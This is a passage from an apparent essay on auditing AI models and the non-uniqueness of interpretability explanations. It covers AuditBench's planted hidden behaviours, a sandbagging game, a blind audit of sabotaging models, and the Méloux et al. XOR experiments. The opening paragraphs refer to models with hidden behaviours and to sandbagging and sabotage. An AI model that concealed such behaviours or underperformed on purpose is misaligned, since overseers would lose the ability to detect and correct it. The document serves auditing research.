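It is unclear how well these success rates would carry over to a secret that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training of this kind changes a small, fairly readable part of a model, which may make planted behaviours easier to find than ones that arise on their own. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which measures interpretability tools by how much they help a predictor, also warns that results from planted behaviours may not transfer to natural ones.

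Every model in AuditBench also has a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the auditor would wrongly flag a model without one. An auditor looking for a motive in a real system needs to know both rates. The sandbagging game included innocent models, as did a blind audit by Anthropic in which a human and an AI auditor examined three sabotaging models and two harmless ones.

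### More than one explanation inside

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether only one explanation of a network would survive if an auditor could record every activation and try every intervention. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise.

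There are many ways to compute XOR from simpler steps. Here are two of them, for inputs a and b:

| a, b | a or b | a and b | "Or" without "and" | a only | b only | Either "only" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 1 | 0 | **1** |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 1 | **1** |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 0 | 0 | **0** |

The outputs in bold always agree, but the intermediate steps differ, so looking inside the network should show which method it uses. Méloux and colleagues tried two ways of doing this.

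They first searched for *circuits*, parts of the network that can do the whole job alone, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a simple logical step, consistent with the neurons feeding into it. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 such readings.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, choosing a method and then using interventions to search the network for it. Suppose the method is "or" without "and", and both inputs are 1. The "and" step is then 1 and the output is 0. If we replace the state that supposedly holds "and" with its value from a run where only one input is 1, the output should change to 1. A proposed location passes if the network gives the output the method implies after every such swap. They tried only two methods and found 159 ways of locating them in the network that passed, including at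 least one for each method.

Méloux and colleagues also found that preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of locations that passed the swap test from 8 to 3,700. Training one network to compute several logical functions reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions.

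Language models are far larger than these networks but also do far more, so the two trends would have opposite effects. Nobody can search a language model exhaustively to find out which effect is stronger. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers could search only the last few layers, where they found 3,209 working circuits. They acknowledge that large models may differ, but say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear should explain why.

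One response is to count an explanation as good enough if it lets us predict and control the system. Méloux and colleagues discuss this pragmatic view and describe an earlier dispute that involved it. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that an intervention can act through a normally dormant pathway, and so change the behaviour without revealing what usually produces it. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024, partly by arguing that their method's explanations still allow prediction and control.

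That reply is reasonable for someone who only wants the agent to order fewer burgers, but less satisfactory for someone who wants to know whether the agent normally resists them. A dormant pathway could cut burger orders even if it played no part in the agent's earlier choices.

But to answer that question, we only need the explanations that pass our tests to agree about the temptation, not about the whole network. If they all imply that the agent usually feels the temptation and orders salad anyway, it doesn't matter if they place it in different neurons. If some of them imply that the agent orders salad only when the temptation happens to be weak, the question is still open, and the next experiment should be one where the two groups of explanations predict different results.
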